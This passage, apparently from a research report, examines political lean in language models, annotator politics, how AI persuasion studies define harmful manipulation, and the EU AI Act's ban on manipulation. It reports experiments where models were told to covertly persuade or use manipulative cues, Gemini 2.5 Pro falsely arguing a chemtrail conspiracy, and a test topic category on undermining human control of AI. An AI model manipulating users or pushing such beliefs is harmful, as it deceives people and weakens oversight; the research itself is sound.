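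The lean varied by topic. Left-leaning statements scored higher by 0.23 reward points on labour unions, 0.11 on renewable energy and 0.07 on climate change. Right-leaning statements scored higher by 0.15 on the death penalty and 0.03 on taxation. Each figure is the sum of the study's baseline estimate and its estimate for that topic.

One explanation is that the truth datasets still carried political content, perhaps through associations too subtle for a keyword search. Another is that left-leaning statements are more accurate on some topics, so a model that rewards accuracy will prefer them. The results by topic don't fit the second explanation especially well. Scientific evidence bears most directly on climate change, but the lean was over three times as large on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values and interests.

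Fact-checkers could help to settle this by sorting the pairs by whether they contain a checkable claim and which statement is accurate. If accuracy explains the lean, it should vanish on pairs with no checkable claim and reverse on pairs where the right-leaning statement is the accurate one, for example that nuclear power stations emit almost no carbon dioxide while running. If the lean persists on pure questions of value, researchers could retrain the models on true and false sums, which have no political content. If the retrained models still showed the lean, it would probably come from associations the base model learned in pretraining.

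Accuracy can't explain the whole lean in ordinary models, because they also take left-wing positions on moral questions. For example, the models Röttger and colleagues tested mostly wrote against the death penalty.

### What companies ask for

Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba had published about training six model families. All five companies aimed for some version of helpful, harmless and truthful answers, and few of their stated aims concerned politics. In its guidelines for Gemini 1.5, Google asked for neutral answers, "including political neutrality". Anthropic's constitution, a list of principles for Claude, drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and encouraged attention to non-Western perspectives.

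Rules against stereotypes and demeaning language could push answers about gender or migration to the left, even if their writers had no party in mind. They explain left-wing answers on economics less well, since a ban on insults gives no reason to favour higher taxes. A model also doesn't always lean the way its company intends, as Grok's left-leaning answers on the Wahl-O-Mat showed.

Chinese and Western models scored in a similar range on the Swiss questionnaire, which also gives some reason to look for a shared cause of the left lean. By contrast, tuning in Bladon and Bent's study moved all three Western companies' models against China and three of the four Chinese companies' models in its favour. Similar web text or similar tuning methods could explain the shared lean. The lean may also pass from model to model, because companies increasingly tune new models on text that older ones generated.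 Meta said that models had generated most of the tuning data for Llama 3.

### Who rates the answers?

Companies have published little about their annotators, and most of it is old. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI reported a voluntary survey of 21 annotators, who were more likely to be White and American. OpenAI later hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to Chalkidis, 53% were in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, three-quarters were under 35, and 90% had a degree. Anthropic's annotators in 2022 all lived in the United States. About 68% were White, around 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a degree. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but did not publish the number of annotators or their backgrounds. Documents for newer models include even less information about annotators.

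None of these figures covers politics. American graduates are more likely than other Americans to vote Democratic, so Anthropic's group may have leaned left, but that is a guess from group averages. The politics of OpenAI's group are even harder to guess, because more than half of its members lived in Southeast Asia.

The influence of annotators' own views also differed between the two companies. Anthropic let its annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. OpenAI chose annotators partly because their judgments matched its researchers', so the researchers' views could have shaped the ratings too.

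A demographically representative group of annotators wouldn't necessarily be politically balanced. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) selected a panel of 145 annotators to match US adults on age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. They set no quota for party or ideology, so a panel could meet all seven targets and still contain too many Democrats or Republicans.

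### Changing the annotators' politics

Researchers have not shown that annotators' politics caused the lean in any commercial model, but they have tuned smaller models on ratings from politically different groups. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of answers to gender-related prompts from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They tuned seven models separately on liberals' and conservatives' ratings of how emotionally aware the answers were. The liberal versions scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than the conservative versions and did not differ significantly in toxicity. Differences between political groups can therefore pass into a model, but the study didn't test whether the models' political answers changed.

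Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) tested political answers using simulated annotators in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. They tuned two copies of the same model on the same questions and candidate answers. One copy learned from feedback that was 90% Democratic and 10% Republican, and the other from the reverse. Both sets of feedback were based on real survey responses. They then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely.

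The two copies chose different answers on 41% of the questions for a small Qwen model, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral 7B. In all five runs with each model, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave more Democratic answers on average, though some of the differences between copies could be random variation in training. The Qwen copies also diverged on subjects left out of the feedback, while the Mistral copies did so in a consistent political direction mainly on economics and welfare.

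In a single run with an even smaller Qwen model, replacing each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the whole survey population cut the share of answers that differed between the copies from 32% to 4%. The more similar copies could still share a political lean.

The experiment probably gives annotators' politics more influence than they have in practice. The simulated annotators judged answers to divisive political questions, and each group was 90% partisan. Real annotators also rate computer code, summaries and emails, where their politics may rarely matter. The effect also depended on the strength of the tuning. With gentler tuning, the two copies of Qwen differed on only 3% of questions, and the two copies of Mistral on 4%. To measure how much annotators contributed to a commercial model's lean, a company would have to record the annotators' politics, retrain the model on politically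 balanced ratings and compare the two versions.

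## How do AI studies decide which persuasion is harmful?

Annotators' politics can affect a label only where the instructions leave them something to decide. For "harmful persuasion", how much they have to decide depends on the criterion. A study can judge a message by its methods, its effects, the truth of its claims or its topic. To evaluate language models, a Google DeepMind team counted manipulative cues in conversations that argued for and against the same policies. A team led by the AI-safety organisation FAR.AI, also evaluating them, sorted topics into categories before any persuasion took place.

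### Persuading people in both directions

Akbulut and colleagues, the Google DeepMind team, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, covering public policy, finance and health. In the policy experiments, each of 3,603 participants considered one of three policies for their country, chosen at random. The American policies, already described, concerned Medicaid, facial recognition and public broadcasters. The British policies included ending tax breaks for private schools, and the Indian ones included a national minimum wage.

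Participants first rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100. About two-thirds of them then exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of persuading them to take one side. The researchers instructed one version to use manipulative cues. They gave the other version only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The remaining participants read six cards that argued for one side. Everyone then rated the policy again and had a chance to sign a petition or donate part of a bonus to a fictitious campaign group.

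The percentages below come from the study's counts. Participants "strengthened" a view if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to full support or full opposition. They "switched sides" if they crossed the midpoint towards the position they had heard argued.

| | Responses with a cue | Strengthened their view | Switched sides | Signed the petition | Donated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
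| Model told to use cues | 30.3% | 56% | 49% | 40% | 15% |
| Model given only the goal | 8.8% | 55% | 46% | 39% | 15% |
| Cards | not measured | 47% | 31% | 34% | 12% |

This design keeps political judgment out of the outcome measure. Persuading someone to support the Medicaid rule counted the same as persuading someone to oppose it, so the researchers never had to decide which view was better. It also means the study measured persuasion rather than harm. Akbulut and colleagues considered it unethical to cause real harm in an experiment, and even their finance and health tasks offered a choice between two defensible options, such as a steady fund and a risky one.

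Both versions of the model outperformed the cards on every measure except donations, where the difference could be due to chance. The two versions did not differ significantly from each other in changes of mind, petitions or donations.

The two versions differ less in cue use than it appears, because the rates are per response and each conversation had at least five responses. If cues occurred independently, about 84% of five-response conversations with the first version would contain at least one cue, compared with 37% with the second. Many participants in both groups probably encountered a cue, which makes any effect of cues harder to detect.

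The type of cue may also matter. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned a group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the participant. These are correlations, and they were not corrected for the number of comparisons. A model might, for example, appeal to fear when a participant is already resisting, which would make the appeal look ineffective.

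In finance and health, the instruction to use cues did raise persuasion significantly on three of the four belief measures. In health, 55% of participants switched to the other supplement when the model had the instruction, compared with 41% when it had only the goal. Akbulut and colleagues measured cue rates only for policy, so it is unclear whether cues explain those gains. The evidence supports only the conclusion that counting cues is a poor way to predict how many minds a model will change on policy.

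### Eight cues and the judgments behind them

The cues come from a longer list by El-Sayed and colleagues, who sorted the ways an AI system can persuade into six groups. One group, "manipulative strategies", contains pressure to conform, stirring up negative emotions, gaslighting, othering, scapegoating, threats and unfounded guarantees. Flattery, fake expertise and cherry-picked evidence fall into other groups. Akbulut and colleagues consulted experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics, and kept the eight cues they considered most important for people's ability to think a decision through.

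| Cue | Definition | What a judge has to settle about the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerating a real danger or inventing one | How large the danger is |
| Othering and maligning | Giving an out-group negative traits, or blaming it without enough justification | Whether the group deserves the blame |
| False promises | Tempting someone with a result that is highly unlikely | Whether the policy would work |
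| False urgency or scarcity | Pressing for a decision by stressing limited time or supply | Whether the deadline is real |
| Doubt in environment | Raising questions about information from people or institutions, such as the news media | Nothing, on the wording alone |
| Doubt in perception | Questioning someone's perspective, abilities or memory | Very little |
| Appeal to guilt | Making someone feel that they have acted badly, or would do so by not acting | Very little |
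| Social conformity pressure | Pressing someone to follow the norms of a group or of society | Very little |

A judge needs a view of the facts to apply the first four cues. One of the study's cards cites an estimate by the Congressional Budget Office, which analyses legislation for Congress, that millions of people would lose their insurance under the Medicaid changes. A judge who doubts the estimate may see fearmongering in a model's use of it. A model that supports the rule might say that work will lift people out of poverty, and a judge's view of the policy will influence whether this looks like a false promise.

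The other four depend more on a message's wording, but they can still affect the two sides unequally. One argument for ending public broadcasters' funding concerns trust, since fewer Republicans than Democrats trust NPR and PBS. A model that makes this argument raises questions about the news media, which fits the definition of "doubt in environment" whether or not the questions are fair. One argument for keeping the funding cites a survey in which more Americans want it to continue than to end, and a model that relies on that survey comes close to conformity pressure. Because each side's natural arguments resemble a different cue, the choice of topic and cues could produce a gap between the two sides' totals even if the judge is unbiased.

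Akbulut and colleagues report cue rates by country and by version of the model, but not by the side the model argued. A breakdown by side would be informative because they assigned the sides at random. If the judge flagged cues in 12% of the responses against the work rule and 6% of those in favour, either the judge must have treated the two sides differently or the model must have argued them differently. Someone could read the flagged responses to find out which.

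The eight cues also leave out cherry-picking, perhaps the most common fault in political argument. Including it would have been awkward because the researchers had told the model to present one side. The cues don't cover ordinary factual errors either, although the researchers' definition of manipulation includes misrepresenting information. If a model wrongly said that most working-age adults on Medicaid have no job, the judge would not label the claim unless the model used it to frighten, blame or promise. With these faults left out, the judge has fewer factual disputes to settle, but the cue rate misses much of what makes political persuasion misleading.

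The cues may partly reflect a normal part of arguing for a side. In simulated conversations, where a second model played the participant, a model used cues in 1.9% of its responses when asked only to help with the decision, and in 22.3% when given a goal but no instruction to manipulate. The simulated participants behaved differently from real ones, and rates were higher with them, but the comparison suggests that much of the increase came from having a position to defend.

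### Who checked the labels?

To check the model judge that labelled the policy conversations, Akbulut and colleagues collected 499 responses from 271 conversations, and 5,401 labels from crowd-workers and more from experts and the research team. They then tested the judge separately on easy and difficult cases.

In the easy cases, a cue was clearly present or clearly absent. Between two and five university professors who specialise in manipulation, deception or persuasion labelled each case. The model judge matched their labels 94.8% of the time. It found 93.8% of the cues they had marked, and they had also marked 92.8% of the responses it flagged.

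For the difficult cases, the team took up to 100 responses for each cue that an earlier version of the judge had flagged and had two people label each response using written definitions and examples. The model judge matched these labels 57.3% of the time, compared with the 50% average expected from tossing a coin for a yes-or-no label.

Experts then labelled a small number of the difficult cases. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the model judge, which is very low, and −0.046 between the experts and the lay raters. The higher figure may be a sign, as Akbulut and colleagues believe, that the judge had learned a more stable idea of the cues than lay people have.

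These results support the large difference in cue rates between the two versions of the model, because a judge that recognises clear cases will detect a difference that large. They give much less support to small differences, such as a few percentage points between left-wing and right-wing arguments, because these could depend on borderline cases.

The paper doesn't report the party or ideology of the crowd-workers, the experts or the researchers. Participants answered survey questions about their use of AI, their attitudes to it and, in some experiments, their health or finances, but the published questions don't cover party or ideology. Vague definitions alone could explain the poor agreement on difficult cases, so it isn't evidence of political bias. But without knowing the raters' politics, nobody can test whether Democrats and Republicans disagreed in a consistent direction.

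Asking the people being persuaded would not solve the problem. Participants in the policy conversations rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the chatbot had given them a balanced and objective perspective. The average was 3.70 for the version given only a goal and 3.50 for the version told to use cues. Both averages are above the midpoint of 3, although both versions were arguing for one side.

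### Sorting the topics first

In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) studied whether models would try to persuade people of harmful things, regardless of whether the attempts succeeded. The researchers told each model to convince a user of a statement. A second model played the user, whose initial belief in the statement was between 0 and 20 out of 100, and a third recorded whether each message was an attempt to persuade. Persuasion counted as harmful because of its topic, so nobody had to judge how manipulative a message was.

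The evaluation has 600 topics, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and "non-controversially harmful" acts. The researchers chose the categories from recent writing on persuasion and AI safety. They also distinguished facts from opinions, and trivial beliefs from ones likely to cause significant personal or social change.

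Language models did most of the sorting within this scheme. For the first three categories, Kowal and colleagues asked OpenAI's model o1 for 100 statements of each kind. Their prompt gave "pizza is the best food" as an example of a harmless opinion, and whether life begins at conception or at birth as an example of a controversial topic. It did not define "controversial", so o1 largely determined which topics counted as controversial. For conspiracy theories, the researchers used a similar prompt with between five and 20 examples. They report checking by hand that every topic was clear and fitted its category, but they don't say who did the checking.

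The controversial statements form 50 opposing pairs, so the evaluation includes both "life begins at conception" and "life begins at birth". If a model argued for one and refused to argue for the other, that would reveal a slant without the researchers having to decide which view is harmful. Google DeepMind's random assignment of sides avoids that decision in the same way.

The last category covers physical violence, human trafficking, mass murder, the sexual assault of minors and the torture of innocent people. Almost everyone would condemn promoting these acts. Kowal and colleagues created the category after finding that nearly all the models would argue for anything in the others. They describe its topics as ones where successful persuasion is clearly harmful and where most models often refuse or hold back. Using refusals to identify harmful topics would be a problem in politics, because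 a model's refusals partly reflect the judgments of the people who trained it. It isn't a problem for torture, since no mainstream party supports torturing innocent people.

Political judgment is most likely to enter at the boundary between controversies and conspiracy theories. Kowal and colleagues describe a conspiracy theory as a claim about a group's secret plan to do something unlawful or harmful. Some people accuse officials of hiding evidence that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, and others accuse oil companies of hiding what they knew about global warming. Both accusations allege a secret and harmful plan, so whoever sorts them has to decide from the evidence whether each is a conspiracy theory, a controversy or a fact. If they label one side's accusations "conspiracy" and the other side's "controversial", later results will show the first side producing more conspiracy theories.

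Three researchers in this study labelled a sample of messages as attempts to persuade or not, but they did not judge whether the messages were harmful. The model evaluator matched their majority view 84% of the time. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement among the three was 0.76 for the non-controversially harmful topics but 0.41 for the controversial ones. Political disagreement probably does not explain this gap, because agreement was lowest, at 0.15, for harmless facts.

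Finer labels were much less reliable. Kowal and colleagues told GPT-4o to persuade with a given intensity and asked the evaluator to identify that intensity. Accuracy was 86% with two levels, 58% with three and 2% with a hundred. Studies that score messages from 0 to 100 for manipulativeness may have the same problem, although this test concerned the strength of an attempt rather than the fairness of its methods.

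### Judging persuasion by truth

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that conversations with a language model could reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. All three also co-wrote the study by Kowal and colleagues, which lists this as a positive use of AI persuasion but treats attempts to persuade people into conspiracy theories as a risk. The label depends on what the model tries to persuade people to believe, so a model could use the same tone, length and attention to the user's reasons in both cases and receive opposite labels.

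A truth criterion therefore deliberately depends on the direction of persuasion, and there is a good case for this. Someone who argues against a false claim can rely on accurate evidence, while someone who argues for it usually has to mislead at some point. In one of Kowal and colleagues' conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to convince a user that airliners secretly spray chemicals to control people's minds. It falsely suggested that long-lasting trails behind planes could not be ordinary condensation. The direction of persuasion was thus a clue to a fault in Gemini's method of persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues also link rational persuasion closely to truth, describing it as an appeal to reasons for believing that a claim matches reality.

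A rule that treated both directions alike would also equate convincing someone that airliners don't spray these chemicals with convincing them that airliners do. An accurate chatbot would then look biased for arguing only one of the two. Most people want a source of information to treat true and false claims differently, and doing so isn't political bias merely because one party's voters are more likely to believe a particular falsehood.

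This defence depends on the claim being false, but claims labelled "conspiracy" can be true. Kowal and colleagues' description would also cover MKUltra, the CIA's secret and illegal drug experiments, which Gemini cited to make its story about airliners more plausible. Even if every fact-check is correct, a lopsided selection of claims can bias the result, just as a lopsided choice of topics can. To compare the two sides, researchers would need a sample of claims that reflects what each side says.

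Researchers can also extend the criterion beyond matters of fact. Kowal and colleagues give raising people's intention to get vaccinated and their concern about climate change as examples of positive persuasion. Strong evidence shows that vaccines prevent disease and that people are warming the planet. But how concerned someone should be also depends on how they weigh future generations against present costs, which can't be determined by checking facts. Calling greater concern a benefit therefore involves a value judgment, though many people would accept it.

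Persuasion can be harmful even when its conclusion is true. A chatbot that frightened or humiliated someone out of a false belief would still cause a process harm. The EU's Court of Justice has also ruled, in a consumer case, that correct information can be misleading if its presentation distorts a customer's decision.

### The same messages under four criteria

Applying all four criteria to the same messages makes the differences clearer. These messages include the two invented ones about Maria, whose insulin stops, and Danny, who is waiting for a carer.

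| Message | Process | Outcome | Truth | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that airliners don't spray mind-control chemicals | Acceptable | Acceptable unless damage follows | Beneficial | Acceptable |
| Humiliating someone until they give up that belief | Harmful | Depends on the damage to the person | Beneficial | Acceptable |
| A calm argument for attacking strangers | Acceptable if it contains no manipulation | Harmful if someone acts on it | No clear answer | Harmful |
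| An accurate argument for or against the Medicaid work rule | Acceptable | Depends on what the rule does | Acceptable | Controversial |
| Maria's or Danny's message | Depends on whether the blame and fear are fair | Depends on what the rule does | Depends on the facts | Controversial |

For the accurate argument about Medicaid, only the outcome criterion requires a judge to decide whether the work rule is good policy, which is a strong reason to prefer the process criterion when the subject is politics. El-Sayed and colleagues give another reason, that manipulation makes harmful outcomes more likely because it leaves people less able to choose well. The Google DeepMind results don't refute this, because they show how often people changed their minds, not whether they chose well.

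But a process criterion can miss a calm argument for violence, which a topic criterion catches. And judging messages like Maria's and Danny's by process still leads to a political dispute, over whether the blame is fair rather than whether the work rule is right.

### The European Union's legal test

European law combines process and outcome. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans harmful manipulation by AI systems, with fines of up to €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, list four conditions, all of which must hold:

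1. Someone puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People then take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

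The ban also requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The company doesn't have to intend any of it, because a distorting effect is enough. The ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion, and the European Commission says regulators should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because the fines are so high.

The European Commission's guidelines mainly cover physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and broader harm to society may add to these in some cases. According to *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, whether harm is significant depends on factors such as its severity and scale, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed and how vulnerable the people affected are. If a chatbot manipulates someone into suicide or ruinous debt, the harm fits these categories without any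 political judgment.

A chatbot that manipulates people into supporting a policy fits the Act much less easily, because a changed opinion is not one of the main harms. Suppose a chatbot in an EU country used invented stories to win votes for a work requirement like the American one. Because the Act includes harm to others, a regulator could argue that sick people would lose their health cover under the requirement. The regulator would then have to show that the votes led to the policy and that the policy caused the harm, and a supporter would reply that the requirement does more good than harm. The regulator would have a stronger case if the stories had led to more direct harm, such as an attack on officials.

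Akbulut and colleagues set a lower bar than "significant harm". They wanted to detect smaller harms, partly because these could add up across a society, and to evaluate manipulation attempts before a model's release, when the outcomes are unknown. A high cue rate in their test is therefore not evidence that a model breaks European law.

The guidelines aren't binding, as *Prohibited practices* from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes, and each case needs its own assessment. The ban has applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since that August. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under the prohibitions, so regulators had yet to show how they would treat a political case.

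## Do people's politics change what they label manipulative or harmful?

The experiments closest to this question are about government policy rather than AI. Governments sometimes use "nudges", which steer people towards a choice without banning the alternatives or making them much more expensive. For example, an employer might enrol workers in a pension scheme automatically and let them opt out. Critics often call nudges manipulative, but which side objects seems to depend on who is in power. Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, point out that the objections came mostly from the left when David Cameron's government adopted nudging in Britain, and mostly from the right when Barack Obama's did so in the United States.

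### The same technique for different causes

In the first experiment, 462 US adults read about five nudges in non-partisan language. One nudge was to tell people how others behave in the same situation. The researchers randomly paired each nudge with an example of its use. Left-wing examples aimed to get more poor people to claim food stamps or more pupils to take classes on safe sex. Right-wing examples aimed to get more rich people to claim a tax break on investment gains or more pupils to take classes on intelligent design, the idea that a designer shaped living things. Participants then rated each nudge "as a general approach to public policy", with instructions to set the example aside.

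Participants rated how much they supported and opposed the technique, and how ethical, unethical, coercive and manipulative they found it. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged the six ratings into one acceptability score, so their results don't show how much the "manipulative" or "unethical" ratings changed individually. The six ratings were closely related, though, so those two probably changed with the rest.

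Both liberals and conservatives found the same nudge more acceptable when it was illustrated with an example that matched their own politics. Three more experiments repeated the test with a different political cue or with practising policymakers.

| Participants | What varied | Shift towards own side: very liberal | Shift towards own side: very conservative | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 462 US adults | Left-wing or right-wing example | 0.62 | 0.26 | below 0.001 |
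| 355 US adults | Bush or Obama administration | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 107 senior state and local officials | Food stamps or tax breaks | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.017 |
| 48 US mayors | Safe sex or intelligent design | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.079 |

The shifts are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.62 moves a nudge from the middle of the ratings to above about 73% of them, and a shift of 0.26 moves it above about 60%. The shifts are estimates for people at the two ends of a seven-point political scale, and moderates showed less bias. The p-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if politics made no difference.

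The results for the 462 adults and the 107 officials are the most convincing. In the Bush and Obama experiment, participants were told that one administration or the other had enforced a pension law, though both had. The result depends on leaving out 73 people who already knew of the law, and the p-value rises to 0.12 when they are included. The experiment with mayors was very small.

Both experiments with the general public also included descriptions without a political example or a president's name. Ratings of these were almost uncorrelated with participants' politics (0.00 and −0.06), so liberals and conservatives didn't disagree about the techniques themselves. Some people did object on principle, since participants with more libertarian views rated nudges lower even without a political example. But when the description included a political example, participants' opinion of the policy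 goal predicted their ratings about three times as strongly as their libertarian views did.

Annotators who label persuasion have a similar task, because they have to judge an appeal to fear or guilt separately from the cause it serves. Participants in these experiments were explicitly told to do this, and many failed. But they had no definition of "manipulative" and were rating a technique in general rather than a particular message. Annotators with detailed definitions might do better.

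People respond to the technique as well as the cause. *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy* found that, in scenarios about healthy eating and voting advice, people considered influence less undue when it engaged a person's reasoning than when it bypassed that reasoning. Politics therefore probably affects judgments of manipulation without fully determining them.

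### Politicians who deceive

Reins and Wiegmann found a much weaker effect of partisanship in *Actual and Perceived Partisan Bias in Judgments of Political Misinformation as Lies*. In two experiments, 1,040 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, each read six short interviews in which an invented politician deceived the interviewer. The researchers randomly described the politician as a Democrat or a Republican. Some participants read outright lies, while others read statements that were literally true but misleading, like Bill Clinton's "There is not a sexual relationship", made after his affair with Monica Lewinsky had ended. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the politician had lied.

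Participants judged the other party's politicians slightly more harshly, but still tended to agree that their own party's politicians had lied. In the first experiment, with 400 people, the difference for outright lies was not statistically significant. In the second, with 640, it was significant for both lies and misleading statements. Participants had an excuse to be lenient about their own side's misleading statements, which contained nothing literally false, but the bias was not significantly larger for these than for lies.

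Reins and Wiegmann also had the 640 participants predict how Democrats and Republicans would answer, and the predictions greatly exaggerated the bias. For misleading statements, Democrats expected Republicans' ratings of the two parties' politicians to differ by 2.4 standard deviations, and Republicans expected Democrats' ratings to differ by 1.6. Participants even overestimated the bias of people in their own party. So if many conservatives suspect that liberal annotators label unfairly, or the reverse, that is weak evidence of unfair labels.

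The choice of topics may explain why this bias was so much smaller than the one for nudges. Reins and Wiegmann deliberately used subjects without an obvious party slant, such as the unemployment figures, and participants knew that the claims were false, so they could disagree only about the politician's party. In the first nudge experiment, the goal itself was controversial, which makes it more like persuasion about abortion or Medicaid, where annotators may object to a message's conclusion and disagree about its facts. But deciding whether a particular statement is a lie is closer to an annotator's work than rating a technique in general. The evidence that people react to a cause they dislike is stronger than the evidence that they react to a party label alone, because only one of the four nudge experiments, the one with Bush and Obama, tested a political name by itself.

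### Loyalty or different knowledge

Democrats and Republicans who label a message differently may not be favouring their own side. *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* describes an unresolved dispute about why people too readily accept claims that suit their group and reject claims that don't. One explanation is that they are protecting their identity. The other is that they know different things, because members of each party have learned more of the facts that favour it. Studies that compare Democrats with Republicans can't easily separate these explanations, since the groups differ in knowledge before the experiment begins.

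A Democrat who labels Danny's message in favour of the Medicaid work rule manipulative, or a Republican who labels Maria's message against it manipulative, may dislike the conclusion or may believe the message gets the facts wrong. The label is the same either way, but only the first reason would justify calling it biased, because someone who is mistaken about the facts isn't necessarily applying a stricter standard to the other side.

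### Annotators who label toxic and hateful posts

Annotation studies are closer to the work of labelling persuasion because they use paid annotators and actual posts, though most concern toxic or hateful language rather than manipulation. They show that annotators' politics can affect their labels, but that neither side is consistently stricter.

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 short posts. Five were prejudiced against Black people, for example by asking why there is no white history month. Five contained features of African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and five contained swearing. More conservative participants rated the prejudiced posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.37) and less racist (−0.44), but they rated both the posts with African American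 English and those with swearing as more toxic.

Political leaning accounted for about 19% of the variation in participants' average racism ratings (a correlation of −0.44). Specific attitudes predicted the ratings better, with correlations of 0.53 for the belief that hate speech harms its targets and −0.57 for a scale of racist beliefs. That scale counts denying that racial inequality exists as a racist belief, so it partly measures political disagreement.

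Sap and colleagues then had 173 people rate 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. Annotators' racist beliefs and their views on the harm of hate speech again predicted their ratings of the prejudiced posts, but their political leaning was not a significant predictor. Political leaning may therefore be only a rough guide to the attitudes that affect annotators' labels.

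A study of misogyny found that right-leaning annotators were stricter than left-leaning ones. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, had 109 American crowd-workers label tweets directed at public figures. In the first phase, each worker marked 15 tweets as hate speech or not. Left-leaning workers marked 28.9% as hate speech and right-leaning workers marked 41.5%. In the second phase, workers labelled 15 different tweets, choosing between "not hate speech" and five categories of hate speech, such as threats and sexualised abuse. The shares marked as hate speech rose to 45.4% for left-leaning workers and 68.1% for right-leaning workers, and the share for workers in the centre was 62.1%.

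Workers who scored higher on "benevolent sexism", which includes the belief that men should protect women, flagged more tweets in both phases. A person can hold traditional views about women and be especially offended by insults to them, which may be one reason liberals were not quicker to see misogyny.

The labelling format mattered about as much as politics. Across all workers, the share of tweets marked as hate speech rose from about 36% with a yes-or-no question to about 59% with the five categories. That increase of 23 percentage points is as large as the gap between left and right in the second phase. Everyone answered the yes-or-no questions first, so practice or fatigue may also have contributed.

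Left-leaning workers agreed with the expert labels more often, at 70% in the first phase compared with 63% for right-leaning workers and 58% for those in the centre. This doesn't show who was right, because the experts were three of the paper's authors, and Hettiachchi and colleagues say that the expert labels are not the same as the truth. The experts also labelled only 50 of the 140 tweets hateful, so agreement tends to fall as a worker flags more. A worker who flagged nothing would have agreed with the experts 64% of the time, more often than the average worker in the centre or on the right.

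Interviews with nine other workers suggest that clear instructions and the fear of losing pay can limit the influence of personal views. One man thought the concept of hate speech was biased and called it "a thinly veiled attempt at censorship". But he avoided subjective judgments in his work because some clients refuse to pay for them. Another said he brought his own experience to the task and assumed that clients were paying for that experience. A third said he would follow the instructions' definition of hate speech if there was one, and otherwise use his own.

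### Labels applied to election posts

In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had 34 American crowd-workers label harmful political content in 1,000 posts about the 2024 US presidential election, with three workers for each post. A post could receive any of five labels: conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation and satire. Workers further to the right used "hate speech" more (a correlation of about 0.14) and "speculation" slightly less (about −0.07). Ideology made very little difference to how often they used "conspiracy".

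Use of the label "speculation" varied most between ideological groups. Centrists used it most, so its use did not rise or fall steadily from left to right. The definition of hate speech may also have affected the results. It covered false statements that damage someone's reputation as well as attacks on identity, so whether a worker labeled an accusation against Donald Trump or Kamala Harris as hate speech could depend on whether the worker believed it.

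These results are weaker than they look because Wang and colleagues' statistical tests treated about 3,000 labels as independent. The labels came from only 34 people, and labels from the same person tend to be alike. Only six of the workers called themselves conservative or very conservative, and only three were Republicans, so one conservative who applied the label "hate speech" freely could account for much of the trend.

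| Label | Texts | Who used it more | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive or racist | Posts prejudiced against Black people | Liberals | Sap and colleagues |
| Offensive or racist | Posts in African American English | Conservatives | Sap and colleagues |
| Offensive or racist | Posts with swearing | Conservatives | Sap and colleagues |
| Hate speech | Tweets directed at public figures, some of them misogynistic | Right-leaning workers | Hettiachchi and colleagues |
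| Hate speech | Posts about the 2024 US election | Workers further to the right | Wang and colleagues |
| Speculation | Posts about the 2024 US election | Centrists most, and the left slightly more than the right | Wang and colleagues |

Across the studies in the table, whether left-wing or right-wing annotators see more harm depends on the label and the texts, so we can't predict from them whether liberals or conservatives would mark more messages as manipulative.

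Hettiachchi's and Wang's comparisons also leave open whether annotators favour their own side. They show how often each group used a label, but not whether it used the label more on its opponents' posts. Suppose conservatives flag 40% of all messages and liberals flag 30%, whichever side the messages support. Hiring more conservatives would then increase flags equally for left-wing and right-wing messages. A gap between the two sides' messages would appear only if annotators treated those messages differently.

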